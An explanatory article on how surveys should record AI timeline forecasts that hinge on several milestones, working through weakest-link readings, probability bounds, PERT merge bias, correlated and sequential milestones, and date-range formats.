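# Recording AI timeline forecasts that depend on the last of several milestones

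## Forecasts that wait for the last of several milestones

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will gain some ability. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, trace surveys of such estimates back to 1972, when Donald Michie polled the participants in a lecture series at University College London. Most of them expected something like human-level machine intelligence to be at least fifty years away. Surveys have since grown to thousands of respondents, but researchers still ask much the same basic question about when AI will have a particular ability.

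A forecaster asked when AI will be able to do any remote office job might answer "reliable week-long work by 2028, learning on the job by 2031, live dealings with clients by 2034". The survey form has only one box, so either the forecaster or the person coding the answers has to turn these three dates into one entry. That entry could reasonably be 2034, an earlier year, or a set of probabilities spread over several periods.

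Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), published a real list of this kind in June 2025. Patel gave two dates for 50/50 bets: 2028 for AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week, and 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. The list had no separate line for AI that can do all office work, so readers had to infer one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, commented that he "also" had "roughly 2032 medians to things going crazy", which takes the later of the two dates as Patel's date for the whole. That was a fair guess, since Patel had tied very large economic effects to learning on the job, but Patel never said whether the tax milestone had to come as well. (The dates themselves are out of date. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming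 for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.)

The recorded date matters because people use it to plan. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe 2024 wargaming exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues advise governments not to optimize around a single date and to set observable triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI that completes multiweek software projects by itself. That trigger is much closer to the forecaster's 2028 milestone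 than to the 2034 one. Recording only "2034" therefore deprives planners of useful information, especially since dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI under any definition. If only "2028" is recorded, planners will expect AI to do the whole range of office work six years earlier than the forecaster does.

### The latest date

The ability whose arrival date the survey asks about is the target capability. In the example it is AI that can do any remote office job. A component milestone is one of the things that AI must achieve before the target capability counts as reached. If AI must meet all the component milestones, and needs nothing beyond them, then the target capability arrives when the last one does. Writing T for its arrival date and T_A, T_B and T_C for the dates of three components,

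T = max(T_A, T_B, T_C).

With the dates in the example, T is the latest of 2028, 2031 and 2034, which is 2034. If AI managed week-long work in 2027, T would still be 2034. T would be earlier only if AI could handle live dealings with clients sooner.

"Weakest-link forecast" is a descriptive label for a forecast with this structure. A surveyor or reader makes a weakest-link reading by treating a forecaster's several dates as joint requirements and recording the latest as the date of the target capability. Greenblatt's comment comes close to such a reading. The reading is correct if the forecaster made a weakest-link forecast, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

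Survey designers often define the target capability so that it depends on the last of several milestones, usually with the word "every". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Taken literally, HLMI arrives only when machines have mastered the last of an enormous number of tasks, so a single difficult task can delay it. The AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus has only four conditions. As of February 2026, its forecasters gave an average 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts.

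The formula assumes that AI "needs nothing beyond" the components, which may not hold. One system might manage week-long work while another learns on the job, and an employer who wanted a single system to do both would have to wait until somebody combined them. T would then be later than the latest listed date. The formula still works if the forecaster adds the combination as another milestone, or words the milestones so that one system has to meet them all.

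So far the dates have been certain, which no serious forecaster's are. The natural way to express a doubtful date is a cumulative probability, the probability that something has happened by a given date. The median year is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, so the years in Patel's 50/50 bets are median years. The formula for T carries over directly. The target capability has arrived by the end of year t only if every component has arrived by then:

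P(T ≤ t) = P(T_A ≤ t and T_B ≤ t and T_C ≤ t).

When a forecast requires several milestones, recording only the slowest one's date usually gives a date that is too early, because the probability that all of them have happened is usually lower than the probability of each one alone.

### Answer formats

A single year is the simplest format and the hardest to interpret. It does not show whether a forecaster who writes 2034 means the median year, the most likely year, or a year by which the ability will almost certainly exist.

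A fixed-probabilities question removes the doubt by naming probabilities and asking for the year at which each is reached. A fixed-years question names years and asks for the probability by each. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used both in their HLMI survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Half of the researchers said how many years would pass before a milestone had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure was 40 years, a slip in an earlier survey that Grace and colleagues kept so that the results could be compared. Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through them.

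The fourth format is a date-range split, which gives each successive range of dates a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Informal forecasts often resemble this format. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, write that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their forecast gives a single date range and uses the word "likely" instead of a numerical probability.

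The last three formats are interchangeable for a forecaster with a complete and consistent view. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) tabulates an example, the combined forecast for human-level or high-level machine intelligence from one group of machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019. By probability, the forecast is 2034 for 10%, 2060 for 50% and 2107 for 90%. By year, it is 5.0% by 2030, 18.1% by 2040, 34.2% by 2050 and 49.7% by 2060. Subtracting neighbouring figures gives a date-range split of 5.0% up to 2030, then 13.1%, 16.1% and 15.5% for the next three decades, with 50.3% left over for everything after 2060.

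Real respondents' answers change with the question format, and some respondents mistake one format for another. Grace and colleagues found 196 participants who gave lower probabilities for later dates, although a cumulative probability cannot fall. Seven of them had also answered fixed-years questions with numbers that summed to 100%, presumably because they thought they were meant to divide the probability among date ranges.

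A single forecaster may also use different formats for different events. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, and a median year of 2040 for full automation. These two forecasts belong on separate curves because they are about different events.

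### Where "never" goes

All four formats need a way to record the answer "never", which is especially important for weakest-link forecasts. If any component milestone is never reached, neither is the target capability, so doubt about any component is also doubt about the target.

A survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues gives weak evidence of this. In 2018 they asked conference attendees when AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of handling various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. They left the answers open-ended and counted anything above 5,000 years as "never". Of the 164 people who completed the survey, fifteen gave at least one such answer. Five of them did so for AI systems that could together do 50% of the tasks, and all fifteen did so for 99%. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with people seeing permanent obstacles mainly in the last few tasks.

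Researchers have handled "never" in several ways. Müller and Bostrom, in a survey begun in 2012, offered it as an explicit option beside a maximum of 5,000 years. Grace and colleagues had no such option, but some respondents typed "never" or "infinity", which the researchers recoded as 100,000,000 years. They report that the exact number did not affect the analysis. However, they fitted gamma distributions, which always approach 100%, so even a respondent who believes there is a 30% chance of "never" gets a curve that implies the milestone will eventually happen. On a fixed-years form, such a respondent can give a low probability for the last year listed, but readers can't tell whether the remaining probability means "later" or "never". A date-range split can separate the two if the form has one entry for "after the last date" and another for "never". A form that asks for a single year has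 to accept "never" as an answer.

Another solution is to ask two questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which respondents first gave the probability that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then the year, assuming this happens. The median expert gave 80% for the first question and, for the second, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median year of 2050 therefore assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100. If the panel's medians were one person's forecast, the overall probability by 2050 would be 80% of 50%, or 40%. It would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, which a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts at about 2057, seven years later than the conditional median.

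### A hypothetical forecaster

The table gives an invented forecaster's cumulative probabilities for the three component milestones in the opening example. With these beliefs fully written down, we can see what information each record keeps and loses.

| Component milestone | By end of 2028 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reliable week-long work | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| B: learning on the job | 20% | 60% | 90% |
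| C: live dealings with clients | 10% | 40% | 80% |

The numbers fit the spoken forecast. A's probability passes 50% before the end of 2028, and linear interpolation between the columns gives median years of 2031 for B and 2034 for C. The table also includes details the spoken forecast omitted, such as the 20% chance that AI still cannot deal with clients live at the end of 2040, which covers both gaining that ability later and never gaining it.

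Even so, the table does not fully describe the forecaster's beliefs. It does not show how the dates are correlated, for instance whether client work would also come late if learning on the job did. It also has no row for the target capability, and nobody can fill one in without knowing what the forecaster meant by the list.

### Two meanings of a list of dates

The forecast could mean that AI needs all three abilities to do any remote office job, or that the forecaster does not know which of the three will be enough. Under the second meaning, AI that works reliably for a week might be enough if it can keep good written notes in place of learning and answer clients by email. Or it might fall short until it can learn on the job, or until it can handle a live call. The forecaster gives a date for each case and believes that only one is true.

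In the 2025 essay, Patel thought that AI could not work as an actual employee without progress on learning, however many separate tasks it could do, which makes learning on the job a requirement. Greenblatt answered that most useful tasks were limited by something else. He expected AI to fully automate AI research before it matched the best humans at learning efficiently on the job. In his view, then, human-level learning was not a component milestone for automating AI research, and its date should not be included in the maximum.

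The difference matters even if every date is certain. Suppose the three abilities will arrive in 2028, 2031 and 2034. If AI needs all of them, the probability that it can do any remote office job by the end of 2031 is zero, and the median year is 2034. If only one matters, and the forecaster thinks each is equally likely to be the one, the probability is two thirds and the median year is 2031. The record should follow the latest date in the first case and be a mixture, a weighted average of the forecasts for the separate possibilities, in the second. Recording 2034 in the second case would put the median three years too late.

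## Recording the date of the slowest milestone

When a target capability requires every ability on a forecaster's list, the weakest-link rule is to record the latest median year among those abilities as the capability's median year. For the hypothetical office-work forecaster, that year is 2034.

A surveyor really wants the median of the latest date. The rule gives the latest of the medians, which can be a different year:

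recorded year = max(median of T_A, median of T_B, median of T_C)

true median = median of max(T_A, T_B, T_C).

Suppose four friends agree to meet for dinner, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by eight. The latest of their four median arrival times is then eight o'clock. But if they travel separately, the chance that all four have arrived by eight is only one in sixteen.

A reader can also apply the rule to a whole forecast by taking the lowest component probability at each date. The lowest figure may belong to different milestones at different dates. For example, a forecaster might give a fourth requirement, such as a legal change, a 50% chance by 2030 but only 70% by 2040, because they think it may never happen. Client work has the later median, but its 80% chance by 2040 is higher than the legal change's 70%. Copying the client-work curve would then overstate the chance that AI can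 do the whole job by 2040.

### When the slowest milestone is enough

The recorded year is exactly right if the same milestone comes last in every future that the forecaster considers possible. For example, if a forecaster is sure that AI will manage week-long work and learning on the job by the end of 2032, and sees no chance of live client work before 2033, the target capability will arrive on the same day as client work. The two then have the same probability at every date and therefore the same median.

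Recording the slowest milestone's date works almost as well when the other milestones are nearly certain, rather than certain, to have been reached by then. If there is a 3% chance that at least one of them is still missing on a given date, the slowest milestone's probability for that date overstates the target's by at most three percentage points.

A wide gap between medians does not guarantee this. The hypothetical forecaster's median for learning on the job is three years before the one for client work. But straight-line interpolation leaves a 32.5% chance that AI still can't learn on the job at the end of 2034, when the probability of client work reaches 50%. That chance is too large to ignore. Week-long work matters much less because it has only a 7.5% chance of still being missing then.

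The rule is also exact when the milestones are nested, so that AI cannot reach the last without having reached the rest. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, describes three such thresholds for a sector of the economy. A sector reaches adequacy once machines could keep producing something without humans, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the humans would. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would raise productivity. Chess has reached supremacy, since unaided computers win more games per dollar than teams of humans and computers. Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody could do farm work.

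The nesting follows from the definitions. Losing the AI systems cannot reduce a sector's output by more than 100%, so at parity losing the humans must reduce it by less than 100%, which is adequacy. At supremacy losing the humans doesn't reduce output, so losing the AI systems is worse as long as they contribute anything, which is parity. Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The date for supremacy fully answers a survey question about supremacy.

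Cotra also applies the thresholds to AI production, meaning the chips, factories, power plants and everything else that AI systems run on. Cotra expects research to come first because the resulting AI systems could quickly learn the physical skills that production needs, but this order is only a prediction. A forecaster who doubts this order, and whose target requires supremacy in both sectors, has to treat them as separate requirements.

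### Upper and lower bounds

Most lists are neither nested nor dominated by one milestone. Even so, the component probabilities limit what the probability of the whole can be.

The upper limit holds because every future in which AI has all the abilities by year t is also a future in which it has the first one by year t, and the same is true of each of the others. Therefore

P(T ≤ t) ≤ the smallest of P(T_A ≤ t), P(T_B ≤ t) and P(T_C ≤ t).

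Before the latest component median, at least one component has a less than 50% chance of having been reached, so the target does too. The target's median is therefore the same as or later than the latest component median. As a result, the weakest-link rule never gives a date that is too late when applied to a complete list of true requirements.

For the lower limit, consider how the target can fail to arrive by year t. At least one component must be missing, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances of each being missing. With n components whose probabilities by year t are p_1, p_2 and so on up to p_n, this gives

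P(T ≤ t) ≥ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n − (n − 1),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The target's probability falls to this limit when no two components are ever missing together, so that their chances of failure add up without overlap.

The table applies both limits to the hypothetical forecaster. The middle row is for independent milestones, meaning news about one would not change the forecaster's probabilities for the others. In that case the three probabilities multiply.

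| Probability that AI can do any remote office job | By end of 2028 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Independent milestones | 1.2% | 21.6% | 72% |
| Lower bound | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The middle figure for 2032, for example, is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216. The lower bound for 2040 is 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 − 2 = 0.7.

If the milestones are independent, a straight line between 21.6% and 72% reaches 50% in mid-2037. Interpolating each milestone separately and then multiplying gives a date just after the end of 2037. The weakest-link reading assigns 50% to the end of 2034, when independence gives only 31%.

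The lower bound reaches 50% at the end of 2038. So if the interpolation is fair, the true median lies between the end of 2034 and the end of 2038, however the three dates are related. This four-year range is wide, but it follows from the component forecasts alone. The relation between the milestones matters more in 2032, when the bounds are 40 points apart, than in 2040, when they are only ten points apart. The gap is smaller in 2040 because each ability is likely to exist by then, which leaves less chance of them failing separately.

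### Equal medians and merge event bias

For independent milestones, the weakest-link reading is least accurate when they all have the same median. Each milestone has a 50% chance of being met by that year, so the reading would record 50% however many milestones there are. The chance that AI has met all of them is actually 25% for two milestones, 12.5% for three and 3.1% for five.

The resulting error in years depends on how uncertain the dates are. Suppose each milestone's cumulative probability rises in a straight line from zero at the end of 2029 to 100% at the end of 2039, with a median at the end of 2034. If the milestones are independent, two of them have a 50% chance of both being reached when each has a probability of about 71%, which happens about two years after the recorded date. With three milestones, each needs a probability of 79%, which puts the target's median about three years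 after the recorded date. With five, each needs 87%, and the delay is nearly four years. If the range of possible dates were twice as wide around the same median, the delays would be twice as long.

Dependence between two milestones can further lower the chance of having both by their shared median date. If they compete for the same researchers and computers, success with one may delay the other. In the extreme case, exactly one of them always arrives by that date, so the chance of having both by then is zero.

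Project managers ran into this problem in the 1950s. Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*, traces it to the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), which consultants and the US Navy described in 1959 for the Polaris missile program. A planner using PERT estimates an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration for every activity. To get the activity's average duration, the planner adds the optimistic figure, four times the most likely figure and the pessimistic figure, then divides the sum by six. The planner then finds the chain of activities with the longest total, called the critical path, and uses its average length as the average length of the project.

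That procedure leaves out every other chain. If a launch needs both an engine and a guidance system, and the engine has the longer expected schedule, PERT gives the engine's date even though the guidance system might well finish later. The resulting underestimate is now called merge bias, or merge event bias, because it arises where parallel paths merge. PERT's creators acknowledged in the original paper that their estimated times were "always too small".

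One of them, Charles Clark, went on to study the maximum of several uncertain quantities. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for two quantities with a joint normal distribution, and approximations for more than two. Let the two dates have averages μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ. The average of the later date is

μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) + aφ(α),

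where a = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) and α = (μ₁ − μ₂)/a. Here Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution and φ its density.

If two independent milestones have the same average date, each with a standard deviation of three years, the later one arrives on average 1.7 years after that date. If their average dates are instead six years apart, the average delay beyond the later date shrinks to about two months. The medians behave in much the same way.

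Later work on PERT reached the same conclusion for whole projects. According to Ballesteros-Pérez, MacCrimmon and Ryavec found in 1964 that PERT underestimates a project's length unless one path is clearly longer than the others. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project in which the bias was very large, and attributes such bias to parallel paths with similar averages and large variances. AI forecasts often meet both conditions, because forecasters are unsure of each date by many years and the remaining obstacles tend to include several that look about equally hard.

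Adding milestones also makes a delay more likely. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, gives the example of a building that needs an electrical and a plumbing test before completion. If each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. A third test with the same odds lowers it to 22%. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship, the third National Security Cutter, whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 converging activities. The delivery was already five days behind schedule, although a review two months earlier had listed only one risk for the entire program.

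An AI milestone defined by "every task" is like a delivery that depends on thousands of activities all being finished. But multiplying thousands of separate probabilities would be wrong, because AI systems do not acquire office skills independently.

### Shared causes

Much of what makes the date of one AI milestone uncertain also makes the others uncertain. If researchers find a better training method, or companies build data centers faster than expected, AI may both learn on the job and handle clients sooner. This positive dependence raises the target's probability from the figure that assumes independence towards the upper bound.

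Suppose the hypothetical forecaster thinks that AI research is equally likely to go fast or slowly. In the fast case, the chances of the three abilities by the end of 2032 are 98%, 90% and 70%. In the slow case, they are 82%, 30% and 10%. The averages are 90%, 60% and 40%, as before. If the milestones are independent within each case, the chance of having all three is 61.7% in the fast case and 2.5% in the slow one, which averages to 32.1%. Without the shared cause, it was 21.6%. The weakest-link reading gives 40%, so the shared cause reduces its error by a little over half, from 18.4 to 7.9 percentage points.

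Clark's formula has the same feature. When the milestones have the same average date and each has a standard deviation of three years, the extra delay falls from 1.7 years with no correlation to 1.2 years with a correlation of 0.5, and to zero with perfect correlation.

In November 2026, one piece of evidence about the speed of AI research changed several forecasts at once. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up by November a chance of under 4%. They now expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers sooner, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top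 human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They also reran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. In those futures, the median date for replacing human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, most of which left out further acceleration, mostly gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. In a model like this, the current speed of research is evidence about the date of every later milestone.

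Faster research also shortens the intervals between milestones. If everything that remains takes half as long, a six-year interval becomes three years, and an error of two and a half years in the recorded date becomes fifteen months. The error shrinks this way only for milestones that research can speed up. A new law or a new power plant may take as long as before, which would make it more likely to come last.

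### Milestones in sequence

Everything so far has assumed that work on the milestones can proceed in parallel, but sometimes work on one can begin only after another is complete. Ballesteros-Pérez uses dice to explain the difference. If an activity takes as many days as a die shows, it takes 3.5 days on average. Two activities in sequence take the sum of two dice, which averages 7 days. Two in parallel take the higher of two dice, which averages about 4.5 days.

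Now suppose AI becomes able to learn on the job at the end of 2031, and live client work needs three more years of development that cannot begin until then. The target capability would arrive at the end of 2034. But if a surveyor asks about client work separately, a forecaster answering at the end of 2026 might assume that development can begin immediately and answer 2029. The latest date on the list would then be 2031, three years too early.

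The weakest-link rule still works for milestones in a sequence if each milestone's date includes the wait for the earlier ones. It fails when forecasters date each milestone as if the others were already in place. A list of years alone does not show which kind of date the forecasters gave.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explicitly handled a sequence of milestones. It accompanied AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. For one of their two models, "benchmarks and gaps", they began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research and engineering tasks. The best score at the time was around 0.6, and they forecast when AI would reach 1.5, about the level of the best humans. They then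 listed what a system with that score would still lack.

Lifland and Jurkovic defined the milestones so that each was strictly harder than the one before. A system first has to complete month-long software projects with clear instructions and tests. Next it has to do so in much larger codebases, then with only a vague description of the goal, and so on. The last milestone therefore includes all the others, as with Cotra's thresholds. They estimated the time between successive milestones and added up the estimates. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates.

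| Gap still to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

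The figures are median months of progress at the 2024 rate. The gaps follow one another, so counting only the longest, as if they ran in parallel, would understate the total. The longest gap is 18 months in Lifland's column and 18.3 in FutureSearch's, while the sum of the gaps is more than twice as long for Lifland and four times as long for FutureSearch.

Even the sum of the medians is probably too short. Lifland's 80% interval for working without feedback ran from 0.8 to 45 months around a median of 6, so unexpected difficulty could add far more time than unexpectedly fast progress could save. With distributions this lopsided, the median of the total is longer than the sum of the medians unless the gaps always rise and fall together. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore simulated the whole sequence, drawing the gaps with a positive correlation because an AI system that struggles with one kind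 of difficulty will probably struggle with others. In a sequence, correlated gaps still have to be added. The correlation mainly widens the range of outcomes, because long gaps tend to occur together.

Adding up the gaps between milestones can also give a date that is too late. A strictly harder milestone can't come before an easier one, but the same new model could reach both on the same day. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for some overlap by making the gap for interacting projects very small, because they reasoned that work on longer tasks and larger codebases would already have covered most of it, but they still gave every gap a positive length.

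The model's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. The first two are so early partly because the model shortened the gaps to allow for AI speeding up its own development. A coding error exaggerated this effect. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, AI multiplies the speed of progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the end. Halfway there, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code would have used 3.06. They estimate that the error moved the median by about nine months, which is longer than all of Lifland's gaps except the longest.

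### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

The speed-ups also drew an objection based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this rule, if a share s of the work stays at its old speed, the whole can go at most 1/s times as fast. One critic imagined AI research as about 200 activities, ten of which AI barely helps with. If those ten make up just 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times as fast, however good AI is at the other 190. That would be a serious obstacle for the later stages of AI 2027, which involve speed-ups in the hundreds or more.

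The AI 2027 team replied that their analysis already took such bottlenecks into account. A defender of the scenario explained that its "superhuman AI researcher" is by definition better than the best human researchers at the whole job, so no part of the work is left for humans to slow down. On this view, each milestone in the scenario has its own weakest-link structure and is dated to when AI overcomes its last serious weakness. The critic accepted that much of the objection had rested on reading the milestones more narrowly.

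The reply is partly convincing, but if the definition of a milestone includes every bottleneck, the difficulty moves to forecasting its date, which has to allow time for the slowest one. The critic still suspected that the estimated times between milestones were too short, because complex projects usually run into obstacles that nobody has listed. The definition also doesn't account for a shortage of computing power for experiments, which could slow down even a perfect researcher.

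The group's later model no longer adds up a list of gaps. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 models had. A significant part of the change came from smaller speed-ups before full automation. The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

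In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to date this milestone by extrapolating coding uplift minus one, where coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. For a simplified version of this method, Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

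The full model must still account for the last few tasks. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve with a single measure of AI capability, which is based on computing power and software efficiency. One parameter determines whether AI masters the tasks more or less all at once, or whether a long tail of hard tasks remains after it can do most of them. Rising capability is therefore a shared cause of progress on every task, while the length of the tail determines how long the slowest ones take.

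Lifland and colleagues also had to choose where the S-curve levels off. If it leveled off at exactly 100%, AI would approach full automation but never reach it, because humans would always do some important coding tasks better. They considered this unrealistic and set the ceiling above 100%, so that the curve reaches 100% at a definite level of capability. The date of the last milestone can therefore depend on a modeling choice that barely affects the date of the first 90%.

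### Missing and avoidable milestones

Every calculation above assumes that the forecaster's list of milestones is complete. *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* identifies a similar standard assumption in project models, that planners know with certainty all the activities a project requires. This is roughly true for a ship or a building. But nobody has yet built an AI system that can do every remote office job, so a forecaster's list of what it needs is partly a guess.

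Leaving out a real requirement can make the recorded date too early, because adding a requirement cannot raise the probability of meeting them all. Suppose the hypothetical forecaster forgot that AI must also be cheap enough to employ, and that this has an independent 80% chance of happening by the end of 2032. Including it lowers the chance of meeting every requirement by then from 21.6% to 17.3%. The upper bound, which the weakest-link reading uses, stays at 40%.

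Lifland and Jurkovic tried to allow for this with the last gap in their table, which covers obstacles they could not name. FutureSearch's forecasters gave it 14.7 months, nearly a fifth of their total. Lifland went further and gave an overall median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, when the model's own output was December 2028. In August 2026, Lifland thought the later date looked more accurate. Halstead made a similar correction to the newer model, cutting its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because of unknown obstacles. Both corrections rest mostly on judgment, but they go in the right direction for a list that may be too short.

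Including a milestone that AI can do without can instead make the recorded date too late. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee believes it might never happen. Much of their discussion is about humanoid robots, but they also consider routes that do not depend on robots. A forecaster who requires capable robots, and expects them last, will record a date that is too late if one of the other routes works first.

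In the office example, AI might avoid live calls altogether if clients became willing to do everything in writing. Writing T_D for the date of that change, the target capability arrives at

T = max(T_A, T_B, min(T_C, T_D)).

The minimum appears because either C or D is enough. If D has a 30% chance by the end of 2032, independent of the rest, the chance of having at least one of the two by then is 58%, compared with 40% for live calls alone. This raises the upper bound on the chance that AI can do the whole job by the same amount, and the chance itself rises from 21.6% to 31.3%. The median year for live calls is then no longer the earliest possible median for the target. To find this out, a surveyor has to ask whether the job could be done without the slowest item on the list.

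## Recording probabilities for ranges of dates

Recording a single year for the target capability loses the forecaster's uncertainty about the date. A date-range split keeps much of that uncertainty by giving a probability to each successive range of dates. The ranges must not overlap, and together with "never" they must cover every possibility.

Since 1968, economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters have given probabilities for ranges of growth and inflation. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the same format for the first several seasons of its flu forecasting competition, according to *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023). The paper defines the format for a quantity with fixed lower and upper limits. An arrival date has no upper limit, so the format also needs an open-ended final range and a place for "never".

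Professional forecasters seem to use the format well enough. The European Central Bank runs a similar quarterly survey with around 60 respondents. Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, found that respondents spread their probability over nearly six ranges on average.

### A split for the whole or an average of its parts

The straightforward way to fill in a split is to ask about the whole target. The surveyor asks the hypothetical office-work forecaster how likely AI is to become able to do any remote office job in each range of dates, and the forecaster combines the three component milestones. If the milestones are independent, the cumulative probabilities are the 1.2%, 21.6% and 72% calculated earlier. The first range therefore gets 1.2%, and subtracting each cumulative probability from the next gives 20.4% and 50.4% for the other two. The remaining 28% goes to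 "later or never".

Giving each component equal weight produces a mixture of the component forecasts, which looks like a forecast for the whole target on the page but isn't one. A recorder who has only the stated component dates of 2028, 2031 and 2034 might put a third of the probability in each of the three ranges they fall in. A more careful recorder might average the full component forecasts, which gives (60% + 20% + 10%) / 3 = 30% by the end of 2028, but the result is still a mixture.

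| Probability of arrival | To end of 2028 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2040 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole target, independent milestones | 1.2% | 20.4% | 50.4% | 28% |
| Equal-weight mixture of A, B and C | 30% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 10% |
| Client work (C) alone | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |

With straight-line interpolation, the mixture's median is in the spring of 2031, six years before the whole target's median in mid-2037. Even the weakest-link reading, which gives the end of 2034, is closer to the whole target's median.

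The mixture cannot be a coherent forecast for anyone who requires all three milestones, however the milestones are related, because it exceeds the upper bound at every date. Its cumulative probabilities are 30%, 63.3% and 90%, while those for client work alone are 10%, 40% and 80%.

Different weights would not help much. A weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest figure, and client work has the lowest figure at all three dates. The average therefore satisfies the bound only if all the weight is on client work, which is the weakest-link reading again.

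The mixture is the forecast for one milestone picked at random from the list. Multiplying it by three gives the number of milestones that the forecaster expects AI to have reached. The 63.3% for the end of 2032 therefore means that the forecaster expects AI to have reached 1.9 of the three by then, on average. This is a reasonable measure of progress, but it is of little use to an employer who needs all three abilities.

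### When the dates are alternatives

Now take a forecaster who says "2028 if present methods suffice, 2036 if a new learning method is needed". Only one of these conditions can be true, so only one of the dates will ever apply. Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% chance that present methods suffice and a 60% chance that AI needs a new one. The probability of arrival by the end of year t is then

P(T ≤ t) = 0.4 × P(T ≤ t, given that present methods suffice) + 0.6 × P(T ≤ t, given that AI needs a new method).

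This mixture is the correct record because its weights are the forecaster's own probabilities for the two cases. In the office-work mixture, the recorder made up the thirds, which were not probabilities of anything.

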